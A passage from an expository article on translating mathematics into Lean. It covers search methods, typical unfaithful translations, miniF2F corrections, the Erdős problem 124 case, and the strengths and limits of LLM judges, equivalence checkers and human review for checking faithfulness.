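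*FormalEvolve* (Lu, Wang and Liu, 2026) therefore searches for many versions of each statement. It starts with drafts from Kimina-Autoformalizer and keeps every one that compiles, even if an LLM judge rejects its meaning, since a later edit may correct it. It then repeatedly picks a stored version and has a second model rewrite it, change a small part of it, or combine it with another version. Versions the judge has accepted are more likely to be picked, but each use lowers a version's chances, so that the search doesn't keep editing the same one. If a new version doesn't compile, the model gets up to two tries to repair it. When the search stalls, a simple program rearranges parts of the statement without calling a model. After 100 model calls, the system passes on all the different versions that compile and that the judge accepts.

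The gains were modest. On CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, the search found at least one acceptable translation for 58%, compared with 53% for a control that used the same models but did not build on stored versions. On ProofNet the figures were 84.9% and 82.8%. Lu and colleagues then gave a prover 64 attempts per problem, spread over the versions. It completed proofs for 13 CombiBench problems, compared with 9 using the control's translations. On ProofNet it completed proofs for 45 of 186 problems, compared with 40.

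The prover completed only 34 proofs when given ProofNet's own reference statements. Convenient wording may explain part of that difference, and so may mistakes that made a statement easier. People who checked FormalEvolve's proved translations judged 41 faithful and 11 severely wrong. In another test, on CombiBench with stronger models, including GPT-5.4 for repairs, the search increased coverage only from 86% to 88% but found 1.7 times as many different acceptable translations.

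### General models overtake specialists

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 now do better in a single attempt without tools than Zhang and colleagues' agent does with all its tools. On the 227 textbook statements, 94.3% and 96.0% of their translations compiled, and GPT-5.2, the only judge in this comparison, accepted 83.3% for each. The acceptance rate was 57.7% for the agent and between 10.1% and 13.8% for three specialized translators (Herald, Kimina-Autoformalizer and StepFun-Formalizer). Two provers scored only 4.6% and 6.2%, often because they tried to write a proof when prompted only for a statement.

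The usual test sets may have overstated the lead of some specialist models. Chen and colleagues found that Kimina-Autoformalizer scored 23.6% on ProofNet and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8.1%, but Gemini did better on the textbook statements. A likely reason is that the public data used to fine-tune Kimina-Autoformalizer include ProofNet, miniF2F and Putnam problems, as Lu and colleagues point out. When Yu and colleagues introduced their examination problems, the general model DeepSeek-V3 translated 36% of them acceptably in one attempt, and Kimina-Autoformalizer translated 21%.

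The newest general models may also have seen the textbook statements in training, since the books are public, but the books contain no Lean, so the models could not have copied the translations from them. Zhang and colleagues did not test ReForm or Mathesis, which might have come closer. In their agent, access to drafts from Herald, a specialist model, made no measurable difference to the share of translations that the judges accepted.

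## How a translation compiles and is still wrong

About one in nine of GPT-6 Astra's textbook translations that compiled failed the judge's check on meaning. Lean checks only that a statement is well-formed, for example that both sides of an equation are the same kind of object, so a translator can lose an assumption or misunderstand a definition without warning. Such errors can make a statement false, trivially true, or easier or harder than the original, or turn it into a different true theorem. A prover's results reveal only some of these effects.

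### Lean's values for undefined expressions

Like the matrix inverse, subtraction and division in Mathlib return a value for every input. Since subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, a translator who uses them for "if x − 5 = 0, then x = 5" changes its meaning:

```
theorem eq_five (x : ℕ) (h : x - 5 = 0) : x = 5 := by sorry
```

The equation has one solution in ordinary arithmetic but six in Lean, the numbers from 0 to 5. The theorem is therefore false, although it would be true if it used the integers, ℤ, instead of ℕ.

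In Lean, division by zero returns zero, so 1/0 and 0/0 are both 0. The equation 1/x = 0 has no real solution, but in Lean x = 0 solves it.

Roots of negative numbers are a less obvious source of error. At school the cube root of −8 is −2, but Mathlib's general power function gives (−8)^(1/3) the value 1. One problem in miniF2F, the competition benchmark, assumes that r^(1/3) + 1/r^(1/3) = 3 and concludes that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, proved in Lean that this claim is false for some negative r. If r is about −143.55, Mathlib gives r^(1/3) a value of about 2.618, which satisfies the assumption, but r³ + 1/r³ is negative.

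Language models also make mistakes about these conventions. James Hanson has collected "junk theorems", misleading snippets of Lean that compile. *MathAdv* tested general models on them, and the models could often explain what the code meant but wrongly predicted that Lean would reject it.

### Errors in the assumptions

Many other errors have nothing to do with Lean's conventions. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) examined 400 outputs from one translator. Four classes of error, including lost hypotheses and reordered quantifiers, covered 94% of the human-labelled faults.

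A translator who drops a hypothesis makes the theorem stronger, and often false. This is "x/x = 1 for every nonzero real number x" without the word "nonzero":

```
theorem div_self_real (x : ℝ) : x / x = 1 := by sorry
```

When x = 0, the statement becomes 0 = 1. A prover can expose the error by trying to prove the negation and finding this counterexample. If the original theorem never needed the hypothesis, as with n ≥ 9 in the factorial problem, the stronger version without it is still true, and a proof of it also proves the original.

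An added hypothesis usually makes the theorem easier. One miniF2F problem, from the American contest AIME, is to show that 13 is the positive solution of

1/(x² − 10x − 29) + 1/(x² − 10x − 45) − 2/(x² − 10x − 69) = 0.

The Lean version included three assumptions that the contest had not stated, one for each denominator:

```
(h₁ : x ^ 2 - 10 * x - 29 ≠ 0)
(h₂ : x ^ 2 - 10 * x - 45 ≠ 0)
(h₃ : x ^ 2 - 10 * x - 69 ≠ 0)
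```

Ospanov and colleagues removed the three assumptions of nonzero denominators as unearned help. One could object that anyone who writes a fraction already assumes that its denominator isn't zero. Without these assumptions, a prover has to rule out cases that arise only because Lean gives 1/0 a value. A successful proof doesn't reveal an added hypothesis unless someone notices that the proof never uses it.

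Assumptions can also contradict each other, sometimes because the translator has changed the domain, meaning the kind of number a variable stands for. Here the English is "if x lies strictly between 2 and 3, then x² is less than 9", and the translator has written ℕ where the source means real numbers:

```
theorem sq_lt_nine (x : ℕ) (h₁ : 2 < x) (h₂ : x < 3) :
    x ^ 2 < 9 := by sorry
```

No natural number lies between 2 and 3, so the theorem is vacuous and would remain provable even if its conclusion were x² = 1000. A prover can reveal this by deriving `False` from the assumptions alone. Changing the domain can also make a theorem false, as in `eq_five`, or easier to prove, as when the source states an inequality for all real numbers but the translation covers only non-negative ones.

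### Errors in the claim

The order of "for every" and "there exists" can change a claim completely:

```
theorem larger  : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ m : ℕ, n < m := by sorry
theorem largest : ∃ m : ℕ, ∀ n : ℕ, n < m := by sorry
```

The statement ∀x ∃y, y > x means that every number has a larger one. Swapping the quantifiers gives ∃y ∀x, y > x, which means that one number is larger than all numbers, including itself, and a prover can easily refute it. If the mistake instead replaces a stronger claim with a weaker one, the prover may prove the weaker claim.

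*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean led by Google DeepMind, had an error of this kind in a problem about graphs (networks of points and lines). The problem is whether a suitable graph exists for every choice of two numbers, k and r. The faulty version fixed the set of points before choosing k and r, so the same points had to work for every choice.

A weakened conclusion is harder to notice. In a problem from the AMC, another American contest, A, M and C are non-negative integers with A + M + C = 12, and contestants have to find the maximum of AMC + AM + MC + AC. miniF2F stated it like this:

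```
theorem amc12_2000_p12 (a m c : ℕ) (h₀ : a + m + c = 12) :
    a*m*c + a*m + m*c + a*c ≤ 112 := by sorry
```

The maximum is indeed 112, when all three numbers are 4. But the theorem establishes only that the expression never exceeds 112, not that it ever reaches it. One sign of the weakness is that the theorem would still be true with 1,000 in place of 112. (A program specification can be too weak in the same way.)

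The same statement also includes the answer, 112, which contestants had to pick from five options. Some benchmarks add the answer to the English as well, so whether this is an error depends on the source. The error can be spotted when the Lean contains a value that the English doesn't.

Ospanov and colleagues also made a version in which the solver must supply missing answers. One problem from the 1997 International Mathematical Olympiad is to find all pairs of positive integers with x^(y²) = y^x, and its Lean version now begins with a gap:

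```
abbrev imo_1997_p5_solution : Set (ℕ × ℕ) := sorry
```

The intended answer is the set containing (1, 1), (16, 2) and (27, 3), but a prover could define the set as "all pairs with x^(y²) = y^x". That only restates the question and would make the proof almost immediate. *Formal Conjectures* leaves a similar blank for answers and acknowledges that Lean can't check whether an answer is mathematically meaningful.

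A translator's home-made definition can also be wrong, as in the Bessel example. *Formal Conjectures* at one point had this definition of a polynomial whose coefficients are all odd:

```
def Polynomial.HasOddCoeffs (f : Polynomial ℤ) : Prop :=
  ∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every natural number i, and the coefficients above its degree are zero. Since zero is even, no polynomial satisfies a definition of `HasOddCoeffs f` that requires every coefficient to be odd. A theorem that assumes `HasOddCoeffs f` is then vacuous, and a claim that such a polynomial exists is false. The corrected definition checks only the coefficients up to the degree. Testing the original definition on 1 + x would have revealed the fault.

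### What a prover's result reveals

The same kind of mistake can have different effects, and the effect determines whether a prover is likely to expose it.

| Effect | Example | What a prover's result reveals |
|---|---|---|
| False | `eq_five` | Failure looks like failure on a hard problem, but a proof of the negation exposes the error |
| Trivially true | `sq_lt_nine` | Success comes quickly, and the proof may use only the contradictory assumptions |
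| Easier | `amc12_2000_p12` | Success looks like success on the intended problem |
| Harder | The AIME equation without its three assumptions | Success also settles the intended problem, but failure is ambiguous |
| A different true theorem | I₀ in place of the Bessel function J₀ | Neither success nor failure reveals the error |

An audit of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures*, half of them solved research problems, found 14 that were unfaithful. Four were unprovable, so no prover could score above 96%. Three were weaker than intended, and at most two of those had trivial proofs. The other seven differed slightly from their sources but were still valid problems, at least as hard as the originals. The true number of unfaithful statements may be higher than 14. The project requires expert review of every contribution, so unreviewed machine translations probably contain more errors.

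### The corrections to miniF2F

miniF2F contains 488 problems, each in English and in Lean. Ospanov and colleagues found a mismatch between the two in more than half of them, and corrected over 300 Lean statements. Sixteen had been unprovable, one of them because of a missing pair of parentheses. They classed 88 as simplified and 81 as excessively simplified.

They then tested five provers on the original statements and on a corrected version that still supplies the answers. The strongest, Goedel-V2, proved the following numbers of problems in the test half of the benchmark:

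| Test problems | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| All 244 | 200 (82.0%) | 181 (74.2%) |
| The 40 simplified ones | 37 | 33 |
| The 45 excessively simplified ones | 42 | 36 |
| The 13 unprovable ones | 0 | 8 |

The two simplified groups lost ten proofs and the repaired group gained eight, a net loss of two, so most of the overall fall came from other problems. The simplified statements mattered more in the other half of the benchmark. On the 36 excessively simplified problems there, Goedel-V2 fell from 31 proofs to 19, and an older prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, fell from 26 to 7.

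Not all of this lost accuracy reflects a change in meaning. One "excessively simplified" problem is to find the distance between the two points where y = x² meets x + y = 1. The original Lean statement describes the points by four real coordinates and the equations they satisfy. The corrected statement defines both curves as sets of points in the plane and takes their intersection. The mathematical content is the same, and many mathematicians would probably accept either version as faithful, but the corrected one is more awkward to prove.

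The corrections had a larger effect on a test of translation and proof together, in which Kimina-Autoformalizer translated the English problems and Goedel-V2 tried to prove the translated statements. On the original problems, the pair succeeded 77.5% of the time if every accepted proof counted, but only 49.2% if proofs of oversimplified problems did not count. On the corrected problems, the figures were 74.2% and 69.7%. In the version without the answers, they were 65.6% and 61.5%.

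Corrections can introduce new errors. For a 2021 AMC problem, Ospanov and colleagues give answer options in English that include 0 and log₂ 5, but the options in the Lean version are 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32. The statement is still provable because the right answer, 2, is in both lists.

### Errors in the source

Sometimes a translation is wrong only because its source is incomplete or wrong. *Formal Conjectures* separates these cases from the others in its record of 291 corrected errors.

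| Origin of the error | Corrected cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Translation of a clear source | 252 | 87% |
| Detail missing from the source | 23 | 8% |
| Mistake in the source | 16 | 5% |

Of the 252 translation errors, 140 misrepresented the English, for instance by leaving out a hypothesis, and 103 came from misunderstanding how Lean represents numbers or operations. Only nine were slips of syntax, such as a misplaced parenthesis. But the table includes only errors that someone noticed. Provers regularly search the collection for proofs and disproofs, so the table probably underrepresents errors that a prover cannot expose.

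A detail missing from a problem statement is often a convention that experts take for granted, and a translator who follows the words exactly will get the problem wrong. One problem from the mathematician Ben Green's list concerns sets of whole numbers between 1 and N. Green means it for sufficiently large N, but the first Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards.

The source statement of Erdős problem 728 contains a mistake. The problem is whether, for given positive numbers ε and C, there are whole numbers a, b and n such that a and b are both greater than εn, a + b is greater than n + C log n, and a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!. As written, this is trivial when ε is less than 1, because one can take a = n and make b as large as necessary. Both products then equal n! · b!, so the first divides the second. The corrected Lean statement adds an upper limit on a + b and restricts ε to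 small values.

Leaving out the upper limit made this problem easier because the limit restricts the numbers one has to find. The hypothesis dropped in the earlier example restricts the numbers one starts with, so leaving it out made the theorem stronger.

### Erdős problem 124

A more widely reported case in late 2025 involved both a translation error and a source that stated an easier version of the problem. Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at the AI company Harmonic, gave the Lean statement of Erdős problem 124 from *Formal Conjectures* to the company's prover, Aristotle. Within hours, Aristotle found a proof of a problem that had been open for almost 30 years.

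The Lean statement contained an unintended extra hypothesis. According to *Formal Conjectures*, this did no harm because Aristotle's proof didn't rely on it. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Alexeev as believing that the formalization was faithful to "(a strengthening of)" the conjecture on the Erdős problems website.

In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, Buzzard and Xue, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, Buzzard advised checking the statement and the existing literature before celebrating. He also noted that the proof was very short, which he thought unlikely for most interesting problems. Another participant later thought it reasonable to guess that someone had written the statement down wrong, but added that no theorem rules out short proofs of interesting results.

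Thomas Bloom, who maintains the website, confirmed in the same discussion that Erdős had posed two versions and that Aristotle had solved the easier one. Erdős published that version in two fairly obscure problem collections in 1997. The harder version is in a 1996 paper he wrote with three colleagues, and Aristotle's proof appears to establish nothing about it. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Mindplex also quotes, explained that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, and that without it the problem follows from Brown's criterion, a known result. Bloom compared the solved version's difficulty to that of a competition problem.

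Bloom also speculated that Erdős may have had the harder problem in mind in 1997 and miswritten it. If so, comparing the Lean statement with the 1997 wording would not have revealed the mistake.

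## Checking that a translation says what was meant

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement is faithful to the original, because the original is in English. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) includes a criterion for sameness of meaning in its definition of the task, but according to the paper this criterion is hard to specify because informal language is ambiguous. A programmer can at least run a program and look at its output, but Mohammad and Sheikh point out that nothing executable connects a mathematical sentence with a formula.

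Even a short phrase can have several formal readings. One example, from Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements*, is "f is a constant function". A translator could write either of these lines:

```
∀ x y, f x = f y
∃ c, ∀ x, f x = c
```

The two lines agree for every function a textbook is likely to mention. But for the function from the empty set to itself, the ∀ line is true and the ∃ line is false, because there is no value c to choose. A prover can find this difference but can't determine which reading the author meant, and most authors have never thought about the case.

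Every check tests something easier to determine than whether the translation says what was meant. The checks that take the least effort catch only certain kinds of error, and those that come closest to testing meaning need experts.

### Tests in Lean

Compiling a translation takes seconds. A prover can then search for a proof of the statement's negation or a contradiction in its assumptions. This search would have caught some of the more obvious errors in the translations that Zhang and colleagues collected.

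A proof of the negation doesn't always mean that the translator made a mistake, because a faithful translation of a false statement is also false. Nine of the 227 textbook statements in that study are false as the books state them. Two of these concern compact spaces and fail when one of the spaces is empty.

Trying small values takes less work than searching for a proof. In `eq_five`, the earlier example in which subtraction stops at zero, x = 0 already gives the false conclusion 0 = 5. But small values can also miss an error. One of Claude Opus 5.5's translations concerns the number of different abelian groups with n elements. Lean used a different multiplication from the one Opus intended, so the formal statement in effect meant that this number is always 1. This holds for n = 1, 2 and 3 but fails at n = 4, where there are two such groups.

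Mohammad and Sheikh test a translation's consequences instead of numbers. A language model writes some claims that should follow from the English statement and some that should not. A translator converts them into Lean, and an automatic search has 30 seconds to find out whether each one follows from the formal statement. To get claims that can expose a mistranslation, a program first introduces an error into a copy of the English statement, for instance by dropping a hypothesis. The model then looks for claims that follow from one version but not the other.

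On the researchers' own benchmark of 2,183 pairs of English and Lean statements, this method detected 89.6% of the unfaithful ones and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. An LLM judge detected 63.3% and type-checking 41.2%. The method needs no trusted Lean version, which makes it attractive for new material. However, the test claims also need translating, and a translator that gets a Mathlib definition wrong may repeat the error there.

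A strong prover can also cause a faulty translation to pass the test. In the contest problem whose answer is a maximum of 112, miniF2F weakened the claim to "at most 112". An obvious test claim is that some numbers a, m and c reach 112, which the intended theorem implies and the weakened one omits. But a prover can establish this without using the translation, by checking that a = m = c = 4 gives 112, so the weakened theorem passes.

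### Back-translation and LLM judges

Another option is to have a model translate the Lean back into English and compare the result with the source. This can reveal a lost hypothesis or a reversed inequality, but it is less likely to reveal a misunderstanding about Lean. For example, the assumption `x - 5 = 0` comes back as "x minus 5 equals 0", which matches the source word for word even though the minus sign has a different meaning in the Lean statement.

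An LLM judge can give a single verdict on a translation or score the parts of the statement separately. LeanScorer, part of the Mathesis project discussed earlier, scores the parts, combines the scores into one number, and accepts the translation if that number is high enough. Many correct parts can therefore outweigh a wrong one. Yu and colleagues made 50 pairs in which a small change alters the meaning, such as "commutative group" in place of "group". LeanScorer, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, accepted 42% of them.

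Judges also differ in strictness. In *FormalScience* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini and a smaller Qwen model judged the same translations. For the two strongest translators, over 95% of the disagreements between the judges were cases that GPT-4.1-mini accepted and the Qwen model rejected. A published success rate therefore depends partly on which judge was used.

### Proving two formal versions equivalent

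If an expert has already written a faithful Lean version, a program can compare the new translation with it. The comparison takes little compute, but expert time is expensive, and experts make mistakes. *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) reports errors in 118 of the 371 Lean 4 references in ProofNet.

Requiring identical text would reject a translation for using different variable names. The natural alternative is to ask a prover to derive each statement from the other, but this accepts far too much, as an example from Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026), in *SemantEq*, shows. Mathlib contains proofs that 5 is prime and that √2 is irrational, so Lean accepts this:

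```
theorem unrelated : Nat.Prime 5 ↔ Irrational (Real.sqrt 2) :=
  ⟨fun _ => irrational_sqrt_two, fun _ => Nat.prime_five⟩
```

Each half of the proof assumes one statement, leaves that assumption unused (hence the underscore), and uses the library's proof of the other. Now that there is a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the same trick shows that the theorem is equivalent to 1 + 1 = 2. A prover can show that any two statements are equivalent in this way if it can prove both or refute both.

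Researchers first dealt with this by restricting the proof search. *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced BEq (Bidirectional Extended Definitional Equivalence). To check whether statement Q follows from statement P, BEq gives Lean P as a theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. It then tries to prove Q with `exact?`, a command that searches for a single fact that proves the goal. If that fails, a language model tries to prove Q using only eleven permitted tactics. The proof has to mention P by name. BEq then repeats the process in the other direction.

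Poiroux and colleagues replaced the language model with a fixed series of tactics, which gives the same result every time and runs on an ordinary processor. Their simplest version allows only the tactic `exact?` and requires the proof to use the other statement, so that it can't prove the goal from an unrelated library theorem. It recognized 30.9% of the faithful translations in ProofNetVerif, a set of 3,752 translations that people had labelled. The fuller version, BEq+, recognized 48.3%. *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025) found that the original BEq also missed many faithful translations, recognizing 46.7% of them on miniF2F and 16.3% on ProofNet, although nearly every translation it accepted was faithful.

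Such a test can still rank translators if it misses a similar share of each one's correct translations. *DRIFT* (2025) uses BEq+ this way and cites a correlation of 0.974 with human judgement. BEq+ would be a wasteful filter for training data, because it rejects about half of the correct statements.

Restricting the search also fixes the original problem only while the search is weak. Yu and colleagues collected 50 pairs of unrelated but provable statements, and BEq+ accepted 94% to 96% of them. On the 2,236 ProofNetVerif pairs that people had labelled non-equivalent, BEq+ wrongly accepted 2 with its own tactics, 4 with help from a general proof-search program, and 16 with help from GPT-5.6 Luna. Li and colleagues asked a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to prove both directions for 104 non-equivalent pairs. It succeeded on 43 and 45 pairs under the two loosest of their four prompts.

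### Restricting what counts as equivalent

Two papers from October 2026 therefore change the definition of equivalence so that a better prover can't weaken it. Yu and colleagues define a structure-aware equivalence that compares statements part by part. It first matches the variables of one statement with those of the other. Under the same matching, the two sets of assumptions must be equivalent, and the two conclusions must be provably equivalent without using the assumptions. If neither statement has assumptions, both must assert the same relation, such as = or <, between equal expressions. If only one statement has assumptions, the pair fails.

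| Pair of statements | Same by ordinary logic? | Structure-aware equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| x > 0 → x + y > 0, and b > 0 → a + b > 0 | Yes | Yes |
| P → Q, and not Q → not P | Yes | Not in general |
| a < b, and a + 1 < b + 1 | Yes | No |
| 1 + 1 = 2, and Fermat's Last Theorem | Yes | No |
| n > 0 → n + 0 = n, and n > 0 → n · 1 = n | Yes | Yes |

The last row shows a gap in the definition. Both conclusions are true without the assumption n > 0, so a prover can show they are equivalent by proving each separately, even though one is about addition and the other about multiplication. Yu and colleagues mention that one could apply the comparison again inside the conclusions, but that this would reject more valid rewordings.

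ACE, the program that carries out the comparison, classes each pair as equivalent, inequivalent or inconclusive. Lean checks the proofs behind the first two results, so a failed proof search no longer counts as a difference. With its strongest prover, ACE accepted 58.6% of 787 pairs that a fresh audit had confirmed as equivalent, at most 0.2% of the pairs labelled inequivalent, and none of the 50 unrelated pairs. But it classed 31.9% of the confirmed pairs as inequivalent, mostly because their wording, though faithful, was organized too differently.

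Li and colleagues instead limit the steps allowed in deriving one statement from the other. A step may rearrange the logic, rewrite part of the statement with an equation or "if and only if" theorem from Mathlib, substitute or add a variable, or weaken the claim, for example by dropping half of an "and". Each statement must be derivable from the other through such steps. Their programs inspect the proof term because an assumption can appear in a tactic script without being used in the finished proof.

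Any prover can therefore look for the proof while the rule for accepting it stays the same. A search without a language model accepted 65.6% of the equivalent pairs in the ProofNetVerif test set and no non-equivalent ones, whereas BEq+ accepted 61.8% and ten non-equivalent pairs. In another test, on 511 pairs taken mostly from the same test set, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the proofs and a program audited them. The audit accepted 330 of the 407 equivalent pairs and none of the 104 non-equivalent ones, even where the model had found proofs in both directions.

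These figures use revised labels. Li and colleagues changed 102 labels from "equivalent" to "non-equivalent". They reviewed 88 of these because their own programs hadn't accepted the pairs. People made the final decisions, but this way of choosing cases favours the new method. With the original labels, the search recognized 51.4% of the equivalent pairs and BEq+ recognized 48.8%.

Neither method helps with a statement that nobody has formalized before, and a translation that copies a mistake from the trusted version will pass. An alternative is to compare translations with each other. Poiroux and colleagues had GPT-4o translate each ProofNet problem 50 times, discarded what didn't compile, and picked one of the rest based on how well they agreed. This raised accuracy from 31.0% to 45.1%. Checking for agreement filters out random errors, but a model that misunderstands a definition may do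 so in most of its 50 attempts.

### Human reviewers

Researchers check their automatic methods against the judgments of people who know both the mathematics and Lean, but these people disagree quite often. In one sample from Zhang and colleagues' study, pairs of the three reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of translations. On translations that an LLM judge had rejected, which tend to be harder cases, pairs of reviewers agreed on only 70% to 75%.

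Some disagreements come from carelessness or a gap in someone's knowledge of Mathlib, such as the scores of 10, 5 and 2 out of 10 for the false statement about sets of matrices closed under inverses. Others are about what counts as a faithful translation. One exercise asks for a proof that the map sending x to (x, 1) is an injective homomorphism. The Lean version states only that the map is injective, because Mathlib's version of the map is a homomorphism by definition. Both LLM judges gave this 10, while the reviewers gave it 7, 10 and 6. More checking won't settle such cases, but a project can adopt a rule for them.

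The ProofNetVerif labels show the same thing on a larger scale. Yu and colleagues re-examined 1,127 pairs labelled equivalent and disagreed with 340 of the labels. In one disputed pair, the reference states a fact about odd numbers only for natural numbers, while the translation states it for all integers. The original reviewers had compared the translation with the English, not with the reference, so either version could have seemed right to them.

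### How well the judges did

*Beyond Compilation*, the study by Zhang and colleagues, combines most of these methods. Its 227 statements come from four open textbooks: 97 from algebra, 63 from topology, 48 from real analysis and 19 from complex analysis. None has a trusted Lean version. To pass, a translation must compile and get at least 9 out of 10 from both judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a threshold that allows for a tiny mismatch.

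The researchers' GPT-5.2 agent produced translations that compiled for 198 of the statements (87.2%), and the judges accepted 131 (57.7%). People then checked acceptances and rejections for both the agent and Harmonic's system Aristotle. One expert reviewed the agent's accepted translations, and three reviewers decided the other cases by majority.

| Sample | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
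| Agent: 70 accepted translations | 67 | 3 |
| Agent: all 67 that compiled but were rejected | 13 | 54 |
| Aristotle: 46 accepted translations | 44 | 2 |
| Aristotle: 13 rejected, 6 of which didn't compile | 3 | 10 |

So most of the gap between 87.2% and 57.7% comes from real translation errors. If the expert's sample is typical, about 125 of the agent's 131 accepted translations are faithful. Adding the 13 wrongly rejected ones gives 138 of 227, or 61%, which is close to the judges' 57.7%.

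On the Aristotle sample, the judges agreed with the human majority in 54 of 59 cases, and LeanScorer agreed in 45. LeanScorer ran on an older model here, so part of the difference may come from the model rather than the method.

Zhang and colleagues also used BEq, with 40 translations that the expert had confirmed as the trusted versions. They compared these with accepted translations of the same statements from runs in which the agent had other sets of tools. BEq proved 113 of 183 pairs equivalent, including all 46 with essentially the same text and 67 of the 137 with different wording, and left the other 70 undecided. This supports the judges only moderately, because most textbook statements are provable and BEq sometimes counts unrelated statements as equivalent when both are provable.

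The second judge added very little. Across all the systems, Gemini also accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Two judges that each miss 10% of errors would together miss only 1% if their misses were independent, but 10% if they missed the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes the same problem for larger panels.

Human reviewers can miss the same errors as the judges. One of Aristotle's translations uses Mathlib's `HasSum` to express the assumption that a series converges. For real numbers, `HasSum` requires absolute convergence, which the textbook doesn't assume. A series such as 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … therefore satisfies the English assumption but not the Lean one. Both judges and two of the three reviewers accepted the translation, and only a later check with Lean revealed the error.

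### Errors per million accepted statements

A training set may contain a million machine-translated statements. If the judges were as accurate on these as on Aristotle's translations, 2 errors in 46 would mean about 43,000 unfaithful statements per million accepted. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the faithful share is 85.5% to 98.8%, which corresponds to between 12,000 and 145,000 errors per million.

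How strictly reviewers judge the translations matters at least as much as how many they check. The table shows the same kind of interval for stricter ways of counting errors in the 46 translations.

| What counts as an error | Errors in 46 | Per million accepted | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority of reviewers rejects it | 2 | 43,000 | 12,000–145,000 |
| The same, plus the `HasSum` case | 3 | 65,000 | 22,000–175,000 |
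| Any reviewer rejects it | 12 | 261,000 | 156,000–403,000 |

The intervals account only for sampling error, not for differences between textbook exercises and other sources, such as research papers, or between Aristotle and other translators. The same judge will miss more mistakes from a translator that makes more of them.

### When translators outgrow their judges

GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of the compiling translations by the newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 examine each rejection with access to Lean, and had GPT-6.1 Sol check its conclusions. This review classed only 4 of the 54 as translation errors. It attributed 32 rejections to mistakes by GPT-5.2, 11 to defects in the textbook statements, and 7 to both. The same kind of review classed 132 of 145 rejected translations by seven older systems as real errors.

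The review found only 47 of 57 errors on cases with human labels, and here Opus was partly reviewing its own work. Correcting for the missed errors would raise 4 to about 5. Some of the evidence against the judge doesn't depend on the review. In ten cases, GPT-5.2 accepted one model's translation and rejected an essentially identical one from the other model. Lean proved the two versions equivalent in nine of these cases. One pair was identical character for character, yet GPT-5.2 scored one copy 10 and the other 2.

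A judge doesn't have to get worse for this to happen. Let e be the share of a translator's compiling statements that are unfaithful, f the share of faithful ones that the judge rejects, and m the share of unfaithful ones that it accepts. Zhang and colleagues give the share of rejections that are real errors as

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

By the same reasoning, the unfaithful share of the accepted statements is

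em / (em + (1 − e)(1 − f)).

With f fixed at 10%, these formulas give:

| Unfaithful translations (e) | Errors the judge misses (m) | Rejections that are real errors | Unfaithful per million accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 79% | 45,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 8% | 1,100 |
| 1% | 50% | 5% | 5,600 |

As the translator improves, the judge's rejections become almost meaningless, while a larger share of the statements it accepts are faithful. The main loss for someone building a training set is then the faithful statements that the judge rejects. Twenty of GPT-5.2's 50 doubtful rejections were of statements written in a correct but unusual way, so the filter would favour conventional wording. Using the same judge to train a translator would teach it to avoid unusual wording.

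The row with m at 50% may be more realistic for a strong translator. Its remaining errors are probably subtle, like the one with `HasSum`, and a judge trained on similar text could easily miss them. Nobody has measured how often this happens with the new models, because the reviewers looked only at rejected translations.

Zhang and colleagues tried several ways to improve the old judge. When they asked GPT-5.2 about each rejected translation five more times, it still rejected 37 of the 50 that had no translation error, and it now passed 2 of the 4 that did. Giving it the relevant Mathlib definitions made almost no difference. When a second model, Claude Sonnet 5, also had to reject the translation, the share of real errors among the rejections rose only from 7% to 12%.

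A newer judge may do better for a while, but it needs a fresh comparison with human labels. Rechecking rejections also helps, because Lean can sometimes test the reasons a judge gives. GPT-5.2 rejected one translation on the grounds that a certain permutation was the inverse of the one in the textbook, but a short computation in Lean showed that the two were the same.

The most direct way to check accepted statements is to have experts review a random sample. If they find no errors among n statements, the error rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than 1% of accepted statements are unfaithful would take about 300 error-free reviews, and showing it for 0.1% would take about 3,000. At that level, the result would depend heavily on how accurate the reviewers are, and in Zhang and colleagues' study they missed at least three errors that Lean later confirmed.

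## Formalizing whole theories with teams of AI agents

Translating one statement at a time works only when a library already has the definitions the statement needs. Buzzard writes in *Accelerating mathematics* that Mathlib still lacks hundreds of definitions that modern mathematicians use. In 2026, several companies used teams of AI agents to write missing definitions, along with the theorems and proofs that depend on them.

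Min and colleagues call this theory-level autoformalization, and require the result to be one coherent library. Translating each theorem in a textbook into its own file would not be enough, because two files might define the same concept differently. A proof in one then couldn't easily use a theorem from the other.

### Dividing a proof among agents

People usually start a large formalization with a blueprint, a graph that shows which definitions and lemmas each result depends on. Several people or agents can then work on different parts at once.

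Suppose that the goal is to prove that √2 + √3 is irrational. One agent notices that the square of this number is 5 + 2√6, so if √2 + √3 were rational, √6 would be rational too. It writes down a lemma about square roots and derives the goal from it, while a second agent tries to prove the lemma:

```
theorem sqrt_irrational (n : ℕ) : Irrational (Real.sqrt n) := by sorry
```

The first agent's derivation compiles, but the lemma is false, since √4 is 2. The second agent can't finish until someone adds a hypothesis:

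```
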